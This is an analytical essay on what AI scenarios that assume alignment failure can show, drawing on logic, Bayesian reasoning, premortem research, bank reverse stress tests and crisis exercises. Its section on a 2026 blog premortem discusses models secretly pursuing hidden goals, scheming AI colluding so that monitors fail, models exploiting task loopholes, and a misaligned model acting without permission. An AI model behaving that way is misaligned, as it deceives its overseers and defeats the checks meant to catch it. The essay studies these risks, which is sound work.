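# What AI scenarios that assume alignment failure can and cannot establish

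## What it means to assume alignment failure

An AI scenario is a written account of how artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years, usually told as a dated sequence of events involving companies, governments and AI systems. Think tanks and research groups write scenarios to plan ahead, to warn, or to think through the effects of a policy. Some scenarios assume that developers will not learn in time how to make very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They then describe the consequences, which are often catastrophic and can include human extinction.

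People use the same alignment failure scenario for different purposes, and only some of those purposes require the assumption of failure to be true. This is why it can be right both to object that the disaster follows from the writers' own assumption and to reply that planners of all kinds assume failures in order to prepare for them.

### Alignment, superintelligence and a halt

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) defines it more broadly, requiring systems to act consistently with human values as well as human intentions. A system could do exactly what its developer wants and still violate most people's values. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses a narrower test it calls scalable alignment, which requires a known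 method that robustly gives AI systems their developer's goals, even once the systems are so capable that humans can no longer give them accurate feedback. Developers rely heavily on human feedback to shape their systems, so a method could work well today and still fail this test.

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to the stage before it, when a system roughly matches humans across those tasks. A halt is an internationally enforced stop to developing more capable frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one such halt. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.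 The halt would take effect before anyone builds AGI systems that could automate AI research.

### Three versions of the premise

"Alignment fails" can mean at least three things, and scenario writers do not always say which they have in mind:

1. A particular AI system is misaligned, so it pursues goals its developers did not intend.
2. Developers do not solve alignment before somebody could build superintelligence.
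3. Nobody can solve alignment at all, however long they work on it.

The assumption that one particular system is misaligned suits fiction. In AI 2027, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, a fictional company named OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its AI research fiftyfold. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* says that the company does not know whether Agent-4 is aligned and that a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The story of Sable, another fictional AI, also depends on the goals of one system. Assuming that one system is misaligned leaves open whether the next system, or a rival company's system, would be misaligned too.

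The not-in-time version claims that superintelligence will arrive before alignment is solved. It can be true because alignment is hard or because superintelligence comes early, and anything that delays superintelligence can make it false. MIRI's team holds this version, writing that developers are "not on track" to solve alignment first, though it says it will not fully defend the claim in that paper. Its wording also varies in strength. In one place it calls success "far from guaranteed", and in another it says developers are unlikely to deal adequately with the problem on the current trajectory. Someone who thinks failure has a 30% chance can accept the first statement but not the second.

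The impossibility version has a small technical literature. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property over every possible input. For simple feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves all cases in reasonable time. For architectures that can run any program it is undecidable, so no procedure could give the right answer in every case. For sufficiently expressive systems it is also undecidable whether a given action will cause harm, so monitoring the system while it runs does not avoid the problem. The paper also argues, less formally, that the preference data, written principles and scoring models used in training are all proxies for what people want, and that getting the proxy right is itself the alignment problem. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims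 a related hardness result for safety checks that tolerate some error, and argues that developers cannot collect enough examples of rare disasters to train on.

These results do not fully establish the third version of the premise. They concern general procedures and worst cases, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. The same theorems apply to ordinary software. No procedure can check every possible program, but engineers still write particular programs whose behavior they can prove. A system could also be aligned without anyone being able to certify it. *Neurodivergent Influenceability* has a similar gap, since it concludes that *perfect* alignment is unattainable, and imperfect alignment might be good enough. A reader could accept every theorem and still think that developers will probably align their systems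 well enough.

Alignment may be solvable even if nobody solves it in time. If nobody does, a given system still isn't necessarily misaligned, because its developer might get a well-behaved one by luck. A system can also be misaligned when a method for aligning it exists, if its developer didn't use that method.

What people should do depends on which version a scenario assumes. If one system is misaligned, the company that runs it can shut it down or retrain it. If alignment is possible but will take longer than building superintelligence, a halt provides the extra time. MIRI's proposed agreement, for example, would hold off superintelligence only until developers can build it safely. If alignment is impossible, the halt would have to be permanent.

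### Forecasts, conditional scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. A conditional scenario is an account of what would follow if a stated assumption held, with no claim that it does. According to *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, most methods of judgmental forecasting aim at a likely outcome, while a scenario may be useful even if its probability is low. Climate researchers also distinguish scenarios from forecasts by convention. A workshop report from the United Nations climate panel, the IPCC (2023), describes scenarios as based on a coherent set of assumptions and as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

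A plan can also be written as a story, in which case the writer is recommending the events. The AI Futures Project has published both kinds of scenario. It calls *AI 2027* a "descriptive forecast" and its later scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two scenarios look much alike, with dates, actors and a sequence of events, so readers have to tell from the framing whether the writers are predicting the events or recommending them.

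The philosopher Gregor Betz has worked out what a scenario can support when nobody has reliable probabilities. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, where people know what will happen, risk, where they know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know at most what is possible. Scenarios belong under uncertainty. Several of the mistakes catalogued in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016) come from treating a possibility as something stronger.

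One mistake is to treat a possible future as an achievable one, and anyone who writes a plan as a story is prone to it. Betz's example is a 2011 report by the environmental group WWF, which described a world running entirely on renewable energy by 2050. The scenario showed that this future was consistent with current knowledge, given many favourable assumptions. WWF presented it as a goal people "can and must achieve", though nobody had shown that governments could make those assumptions come true.

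Another mistake is to count the scenarios that contain a disaster and read the count as a probability. The count depends on which scenarios a team found worth discussing. For example, the Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether scalable alignment exists. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It dropped one combination, powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) without large-scale misuse, because it considered that combination less useful to policymakers, although it said the combination was not unlikely.

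### Conditional proof

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction* lists conditional proof among the ordinary techniques of informal mathematics. In a conditional proof, one assumes A, uses it to derive B, and concludes "if A, then B". The proof does not show that A is true, and someone who is sure that A is false can carry it out without inconsistency.

In a 1934 paper the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski described a way to make the bookkeeping visible, which he had announced earlier. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) explains, he drew a box around everything that depended on a supposition. The supposition goes on the first line of the box and its consequences go below. When the box closes, the conditional may go on the next line outside, and no line inside the box may justify any line outside it. A very short scenario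 in this form might run:

1. Suppose developers do not solve alignment before somebody could build superintelligence.
2. A company builds superintelligence anyway.
3. The system pursues goals nobody intended, and people cannot stop it.
4. Catastrophe follows.

We cannot close the box and conclude "if developers do not solve alignment in time, catastrophe follows", because the argument needs more assumptions than the first. Line 2 does not follow from line 1, since governments might agree on a halt, and line 3 also assumes that people cannot stop the system. The further assumptions a scenario needs to reach its outcome are called auxiliary premises, and they belong in the "if" along with the first. A long scenario may contain dozens. Its steps are also weaker than the steps of a proof, because each event is at best a plausible consequence of the one before. A good scenario supports a claim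 like "if alignment fails, and these other things happen, then catastrophe is likely", or sometimes only "then catastrophe could happen".

The same family of systems has two other relevant rules. If supposing A leads to a contradiction, one may conclude that A is false. Reasoning from A can therefore show that A is false, but not that it is true. The other rule is proof by cases. If a conclusion follows from A and also follows from not-A, one may assert it without assuming either. An argument for a halt that worked whether or not alignment fails would need no premise about alignment. MIRI's team points in this direction when it notes that people unconcerned about misalignment may support a halt for other reasons.

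### What the conditional adds to an estimate of risk

Write A for the premise, in whichever version a scenario uses. The probability of catastrophe then splits into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". A scenario that starts from A bears on the first factor, the chance of catastrophe given A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario persuades everyone that this chance is 0.9, and that everyone puts the chance of catastrophe without A at 0.01. People may still disagree about P(A):

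| Probability of A | Contribution if A holds | Contribution if A does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0095 | about 5% |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.007 | about 28% |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.002 | about 72% |

The readers in the top and bottom rows agree with every step of the same scenario, yet one thinks catastrophe unlikely and the other expects it. Nothing in the scenario favours either view. Betz would object that nobody can supply a reliable P(A), and that asking experts for one treats them as gurus unless there is some reason to trust them on that question. Even without an estimate of P(A), the formula limits the total probability of catastrophe to between 1% and 90%.

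The 0.9 is generous because the scenario also depends on other assumptions. Suppose catastrophe has a 90% chance given A *and* those assumptions, and the assumptions have a 50% chance of all being true given A. Then this route contributes 0.45 to the chance of catastrophe given A. Other routes may add to it, but the scenario does not describe them.

### Why writing the scenario leaves P(A) where it was

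Readers often come away from a vivid scenario more worried that its premise is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of an observation, shows when they should. In its odds form, with S for the observation that somebody has written a coherent scenario starting from A, the rule is:

P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)]

The odds on A, the claim that alignment will fail, after an observation equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if A is true than if A is false. A group that sets out to write a story assuming A can do so just as easily whether alignment will fail or succeed, so the ratio is about 1. Somebody who gave A odds of 1 to 19 (a probability of 0.05) before reading the story should still give it 1 to 19 afterward, and somebody at 4 to 1 (0.8)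 should stay at 4 to 1. A story in which alignment succeeds shouldn't change anyone's odds either.

The existence of a scenario that assumes alignment failure can be some evidence for that assumption, because people who have seen evidence of alignment failure may be readier to write about it. If the safety staff of an AI company all began writing disaster scenarios, an outsider might reasonably wonder what they had seen. But the evidence would be whatever they had seen, so it would be better to ask them for that.

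The AI Futures Project, which has an obvious interest in scenarios, warns in a footnote that writing one out in detail can lead people to overestimate its likelihood, because they rate easily imagined events as more probable. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic.

### Three ways a scenario can count as evidence

Some people who dismiss the risk claim that no path leads from a misaligned AI to catastrophe, for instance because somebody would always switch the machine off in time. One coherent story in which nobody does so, for believable reasons, refutes that claim. It shows that the chance of catastrophe given alignment failure is above zero, but not how far above.

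According to Betz, a model's result shows that something is possible only if the model and all its inputs are together consistent with what is already known. He thinks most climate, energy and economic models fail this test because they contain assumptions known to be wrong. A great many stories about superintelligence would pass it, because so little is known about such systems. Calling one of these stories possible therefore tells us little. Philosophers have not settled what "possible" should mean here. Katzav, who defends a rival account of possibility for climate science, remarks that his own argument and Betz's are the only ones philosophers have offered on the question.

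Failing to write a scenario can also be informative. The AI Futures Project asks people with a policy proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it solves the hard problems. It calls being unable to do so "a big red flag", but says that success "isn't enough" to justify adopting the proposal. While drafting its own scenario, the project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying a robust agreement did not exist. It added a crash programme to the scenario to build that technology.

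The same holds for paths to catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skilled team would produce a convincing path 95% of the time if a real one existed and 80% of the time if none did, because writers can gloss over gaps. A success then multiplies the odds that a path exists by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. A failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. When convincing stories are easy to write, a failure is rarer than a success and provides stronger evidence. Either result changes the odds that a path leads from A to catastrophe but leaves the odds of A unchanged.

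Even repeated failure to find a path does not show that none exists. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists considered whether it could create stable microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Its safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allowed this. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but the inference is faulty, because there might be a consistent theory that nobody had yet thought of.

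A scenario can bear on A itself when it implies something that people can check. Suppose a story that starts from A implies that a certain behaviour will appear in AI systems by a certain year, and that this has a 60% chance if A is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If the behaviour appears, the likelihood ratio is 3. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 19 on A moves to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%, and one who started with 4 to 1 moves to 12 to 1, about 92%. If the year passes without it, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, and both readers halve their odds. The evidence comes from the observation, so observations of AI systems from 2025 and 2026 can bear on the premise in this way whether or not any scenario mentioned them. The scenario helps by identifying in advance what to look for, but this helps little if the prediction would come true whether or not A is true. For example, a story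 about misaligned AI gains no support for its premise by correctly predicting faster chips.

### Circularity

An argument is circular when it uses its conclusion, openly or tacitly, as support for itself. "Begging the question" and the Latin *petitio principii* are older names for this fault. In the simplest form, the premise restates the conclusion in other words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* also describes a less obvious form, with the example "capital punishment requires an act of murdering human beings, so capital punishment is wrong". The two sides dispute whether an execution is murder, and the speaker assumes that it is. A circle can also run through several steps, as when someone believes the Bible because it is the word of God and believes in God because the Bible says so. The entry notes that such arguments can be valid, but they give no reason to believe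 the conclusion to anyone who did not already believe it.

A conditional scenario avoids this fault as long as it labels its premise as an assumption. A reader can accept that "if developers do not solve alignment in time, and a company goes ahead, catastrophe is likely" without taking a view on whether they will solve it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* labels its premises by opening each scenario with a "what if" question and a separate list of baseline assumptions, which a reader can reject one by one.

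Reasoning from an assumption goes wrong when someone states the conclusion without the assumption. In Jaśkowski's terms, they take a line out of the box without its "if". Betz gives an example from German energy policy in 2015. An auditor estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on future discount rates and construction costs. The operators had set aside 38.3 billion. The minister responsible took the report to show that the reserves were sufficient, but left out that this was true only under the assumptions behind the lower estimates.

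People who draw lessons from AI scenarios often drop the assumption that alignment fails, so "would" becomes "will". For example, "The AI in the story deceives its makers and takes over, so advanced AI will take over" leaves out the condition "if alignment fails". The argument becomes circular if someone then uses the story to explain why alignment should fail, since the writers assumed the failure from the start. A subtler mistake is to change the assumption partway through. A writer might defend the claim that no general procedure can certify alignment, then draw conclusions that require a particular system to be misaligned. The change is easy to miss because both claims use the word "alignment".

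A recommendation can also omit the assumption it depends on. "Therefore governments should halt AI development" does not follow from "if A, then catastrophe" alone. It also needs some view of how likely A is and what harm a halt would do, or an argument that a halt is worthwhile even if A is false. The probability need not be high. A 5% chance of human extinction might justify drastic measures, but anyone who argues this has to state the 5% figure and defend it.

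Whether omitting the premise does harm also depends on the audience. Lander University's *Petitio Principii*, a teaching text on logic, treats circular argument as a failure of knowledge and begging the question as a failure of debate. People who all accept that alignment will not arrive in time can plan without repeating that premise. If they make the same argument to someone who doubts it, they are assuming what is in dispute.

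## Premortems and reverse stress tests: planning from an assumed failure

Business teams and bank supervisors often plan by supposing that something has already failed and looking for what could have caused it. Scenarios that assume alignment failure usually go the other way, from an assumed cause to its consequences. The planning methods are still a useful comparison because psychologists have run experiments on how supposing a failure affects people.

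### Klein's premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why. The name plays on the medical postmortem, which comes too late to help the patient. The method comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
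4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until the group has recorded them all.
5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's reason for assuming failure is mostly social. People who doubt a plan tend to keep quiet while their colleagues are enthusiastic about it. Once the leader asks everyone to assume the project has failed, explaining why becomes the task, and nobody looks disloyal for doing it well.

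One of his examples is a project to give military air-campaign planners better algorithms. In the premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it, and the team adopted it. In another organisation, a senior executive attributed the imagined failure of a research project to a lack of time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the manager changed the schedule.

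The laptop problem was real whether or not the project was going to fail. Assuming failure prompted somebody to mention it, and after that the team no longer needed the assumption. Nobody in the room concludes that the project will fail just because the leader said so. The charge of circularity therefore has little force against a premortem.

Some of the reasons people give are possible future events, which the team can't check the way it can check a laptop. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. To decide how much to spend on guarding against this, the team needs some idea of how likely the chief executive is to leave and how much the project depends on him or her. The premortem identifies the risk but doesn't provide either estimate.

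### Reverse stress tests

In an ordinary bank stress test, the supervisor describes a bad event, such as a deep recession, and the banks calculate how much capital they would lose. A reverse stress test starts with the loss, or with the failure of the whole bank, and the bank has to find events that would cause it.

Britain's financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, introduced a requirement of this kind at the end of the 2000s. The blog post *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* (2010) explains the regulator's definition of failure: a firm's business model stops being viable when the market loses confidence in the firm. Other firms then refuse to trade with it or provide capital, and may try to end existing contracts. A bank can reach that point while it still has money, so a team that looked only for ways to run out of money would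 miss some ways to fail.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, describes the reverse stress test in *Reverse stress testing* (2023) as a tool "used to increase a firm's awareness of its business model vulnerabilities". That description does not include predicting failure, but the rule itself has a later step that involves probability. Under the version in force in 2015, a firm had to identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and then "assess the likelihood that such events could crystallise". If the risk was unacceptably high, the firm had to address it.

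The two steps draw on different information. Suppose a bank works backwards from its own failure and finds that a freeze in its main funding market, call it C, could cause it. The chance of failure is then at least

P(C) × P(failure | C)

If the freeze has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and the bank would fail in 40% of such freezes (both numbers are invented), the bank's chance of failing is at least 0.8% a year. Causes that the bank did not think of could make the true figure higher. The exercise identifies the two numbers that the staff need to estimate. The 2% has to come from outside the exercise, such as from the history of funding markets, and the 40% from a study of the bank's own finances.

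In 2026 the European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on the 110 large banks in its yearly exercise. According to the ECB, each bank had to start from a fall of three percentage points in its CET1 ratio, which measures its highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets, and design a geopolitical scenario that would cause that fall. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, says banks often chose scenarios such as military conflicts and disruption to supply chains and energy.

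The instructions required every scenario to end in a heavy loss of capital, so the informative part is what each bank had to assume to reach that loss. A bank that gets there with one regional war and a bad year for energy prices is more exposed than a bank that needs three wars at once. The 110 accounts of heavy losses are not evidence that European banking was about to collapse. The ECB contrasts this exercise with an ordinary stress test, where all banks face the same scenario and the focus is on the size of the loss.

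A scenario that begins with alignment failure and ends in catastrophe resembles an ordinary stress test, because the writer assumes the shock and works out the damage. In a reverse stress test, the writer would start from the catastrophe and ask what could lead to it. Alignment failure might be one answer among several, and the writer would have to say what else must go wrong for it to end in catastrophe.

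### Experiments on premortems

Klein claims in his article that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure consultants and managers have repeated ever since. It comes from an experiment in *Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989), which compared people who treated an outcome as certain with people who treated it as something that might happen. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that Klein's wording goes beyond the result. People who treated the outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. The experiment therefore can't show that anybody identified reasons correctly, and the extra reasons may have been poor ones.

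*The premortem* also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues that gives better evidence on quality. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

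The torpedo plan came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against surprises the original planners had run into. The premortem teams found more of those too. This result is much closer to what Klein's 30% is supposed to mean, though it comes from one experiment on one engineering plan with a known history. AI scenarios can't be checked this way because there is no known outcome to compare them with.

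Other experiments measured how confident people were in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, who imagined that the plan had already failed. It fell about twice as much as among students who listed pros and cons, or cons only. Because the cons-only students were also looking for faults, this suggests that treating the failure as certain had an effect beyond that of thinking about what could go wrong. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

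Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether imagining any definite outcome would do the same. They gave 53 students a notice, supposedly from their university, telling them to change their email password within five days because of a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the failure group than in the other two (F(2,51) = 4.02, p = .024), a large effect (d = 0.81). The success group did not differ from the control group. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in groups, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

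*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a larger set of studies, with 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants made predictions about basketball and fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining a bad result lowered their confidence, as in the earlier experiments, but it also made them more likely to explain the result by things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, especially compared with people who imagined a good result. The studies found no difference in whether people then acted to improve their results.

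So it matters who does the exercise. If an AI company's staff imagine that the arrival of advanced AI has gone badly, they may think of a reckless competitor or a slow government sooner than a warning that their own managers ignored. An outsider's premortem might have the opposite slant. Gandhi and colleagues did not study AI companies, but the people in their experiments had less to protect than an AI company's staff would.

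Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people) through a year-long project to make a game. In their premortems, the teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main reasons was excessive complexity, such as too many levels, yet few teams simplified their games.

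### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

When a premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan, it also makes failure seem more likely to them. Planners are often overconfident, and in that case the premortem moves them in the right direction. If their confidence was already about right or too low, it makes their judgement worse. The password notice in the Keysor experiment was imaginary, so there was no correct level of confidence for the students to move towards.

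Psychologists had found the general effect long before anyone invented the premortem. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more inclined to predict one, although they had learned nothing new about the voters by imagining it. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team.

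Explaining an outcome, like picturing it, makes it seem more likely. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977), in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, gave people the case histories of clinical patients and asked them to explain some later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. Some participants believed the event had happened and learned only afterwards that the experimenters had made it up. Others knew from the start that it was hypothetical. Both groups came to think the event more likely. Someone who reads a clearly labelled AI scenario and works out how the disaster came about is in much the same position as the second group.

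Koehler (1991), reviewing this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, suggested why. To explain or imagine an outcome, people temporarily treat it as true. While they do, they interpret evidence to fit it and look for more that supports it. When they are later asked how likely the outcome is, they have formally closed Jaśkowski's box, but they don't fully go back to the way they saw the question before.

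The effect can also reverse. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure before a real exam. Both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind mattered. Three ways to fail come to mind quickly, which makes failure seem likely, but a student who struggles to list twelve may decide that failure isn't so likely. So a long list of ways for AI to go wrong might reassure the person who had to write it, even though it contains more reasons for worry than a short one.

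Experts are prone to this too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries they studied, including the possible break-up of Canada. The possible futures were mutually exclusive and covered every outcome, so their probabilities had to add up to one, but after the exercises the experts' estimates added up to more. Each future seemed more plausible once an expert had thought through how it could come about, and the experts did not lower their estimates for the others to compensate. The effect was stronger among the open-minded experts, whose ordinary forecasts were better, because they were readier to find merit in each scenario.

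Imagining AI failures one at a time could inflate someone's estimate of the overall risk. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that the arrival of advanced AI will go very badly. They then spend an afternoon on each of five ways it could, defined by main cause so that no two overlap. If they judge each one to be perhaps 10% likely, their estimates add up to 50%, even though they have learned nothing about the world. Adding up the estimates would at least show them that something had gone wrong.

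One remedy is to explain a second outcome. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports three experiments in which people explained one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, and led people to consider further outcomes without being asked. In the third experiment, the second explanation helped only if the alternative seemed plausible. A scenario writer is therefore unlikely to reduce the bias much by adding a good outcome in which the AI turns out to be friendly for no particular reason.

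Together, the experiments support assuming failure to find reasons a plan might fail and to lower people's confidence in it. They don't support estimating a probability from the result. A premortem would lower confidence in a good plan as well as a bad one, so the drop in confidence is not evidence about the plan, by the same likelihood-ratio argument that applies to scenarios. Once someone has checked it, a specific reason raised in a premortem can be evidence, as the slow algorithm was.

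### An AI premortem from July 2026

In July 2026 the Windows on Theory blog published an essay called *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. Its author, who notes that his opinions do not represent OpenAI or Harvard, asks readers to imagine that within roughly a decade the transition to AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He then asks what could have led there. He assumes nothing about alignment at the start. The essay describes five families of failure, which can overlap. He does not sort them by whether they need misalignment, but his descriptions make it possible to do so:

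| Failure | What goes wrong | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI to carry out cyberattacks or attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | No |
| Loss of control | AI systems disempower people or cause mass harm | Yes |
| Concentration of power | A wealthy minority or an authoritarian government uses AI to take control of a democracy | No |
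| Geopolitical shift | Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones | No |
| "Hot mess" | Many smaller problems combine | No, though misalignment can contribute |

In the misuse cases, the AI may do exactly what its user wants. If its developer meant it to refuse, one could call its compliance a failure of alignment, but the attack would work just as well with a freely available model that doesn't refuse. The author expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes fixing bugs cheap and gives a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. He is less sure about biological weapons.

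Concentration of power can even depend on alignment succeeding. The author worries about a government whose AI systems would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after its political opponents. Human officials sometimes do, and their reluctance limits what a government can order. The more reliably an AI system pursues its operator's goals, the less of that protection remains. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own to monitor the government than build AI systems that disobey on principle, because he thinks an AI should not decide whether to disobey.

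Loss of control is the only family that needs misalignment. The author thinks a takeover scenario requires a model that pretends to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. He accepts that current models are sometimes dishonest, disobey instructions or exploit loopholes in their tasks, but he argues that when a model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to that task. He calls this "bounded misalignment".

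The difference affects whether developers can use AI to supervise AI. If failures are bounded, a second model checking the first will sometimes miss a problem, but the two won't work together to hide it, so adding monitors makes detection more likely. If all the models secretly share a goal, adding monitors doesn't help. Some people reply that models may already be scheming and hiding it well. The author proposes monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming while they are still bad at it. This assumes that they stay bad at it long enough for somebody to notice. He acknowledges that he has not defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that failures will stay bounded as models improve.

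He also allows that bounded misalignment could do great harm once AI systems help build their successors. He treats misalignment as a quantity that changes continuously during this process, and expects it to grow or shrink because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, but writes that this "remains to be seen".

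In his example of a "hot mess", people blame AI for job losses, and public hostility slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest clients. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and stops the general release of new models. The best systems are now used only inside the laboratories and for national security. Rumours about their powers spread, partly because once or twice a misaligned model has acted in the outside world without permission. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

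This story includes a misaligned model but doesn't need one, since a leaked document could have started the same rumours. Removing misalignment from all five families would eliminate only loss of control. That doesn't make loss of control a fifth of the danger, but someone who began by assuming alignment failure would probably have described the second row of the table in detail and never considered the others.

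That would matter for policy, because a measure against one failure can make another worse. Restricting the best models to the government and a few trusted companies makes misuse harder but also concentrates power. In the "hot mess" story, the same restriction is one of the steps that lead to war. The author sees a similar tradeoff in pausing AI development. He finds a pause most attractive as a way to let safety research catch up, but thinks it could also entrench the leading companies, and that very intrusive verification could concentrate power. He wants a verified pause to remain an option.

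The essay is an unusual premortem because one person wrote it about a process that nobody is in charge of, whereas Klein's method has a team, a specific plan and a manager who can change it. There are no silent colleagues to draw out, so the experiments with teams provide little evidence of how well the essay works.

The author guesses that if the transition goes badly, it will be through a "hot mess". He also thinks it will more likely than not go well, and calls himself an optimist. The first judgement is about what would cause a failure, which is what a premortem is meant to identify. The second is about how likely failure is, and it doesn't follow from the five families. A pessimist could therefore accept his whole account of how disaster would happen, including the guess about the "hot mess".

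## Two crisis exercises: a smallpox attack and a rogue AI

Governments rehearse for emergencies by putting officials in an invented crisis and recording what they do. Like a premortem, such an exercise can reveal what officials would lack if the crisis came, but not how likely the crisis is. The designers must also choose many details, such as how fast a disease spreads, and some of the officials' difficulties result from those choices. Repeating the exercise with a detail changed can show which findings depend on it.

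In Dark Winter, an American exercise from 2001, terrorists release smallpox. In Robot Insurgency, from 2025, AI systems escape human control. In both exercises, the players act as members of the National Security Council, which advises the American president on foreign and military affairs.

### Dark Winter, June 2001

Dark Winter took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. Working journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense designed the exercise with two colleagues from ANSER, a research institute.

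*Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) scripts three National Security Council meetings set in December 2002. At the first, on 9 December, the players learn of 20 confirmed smallpox cases in Oklahoma City and suspected cases in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Briefers tell them that smallpox has no treatment, that it kills at least 30% of those who catch it, and that about 80% of Americans are susceptible. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine. The players chose to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts, along with health and public safety workers in the affected states, and to reserve some doses for the military.

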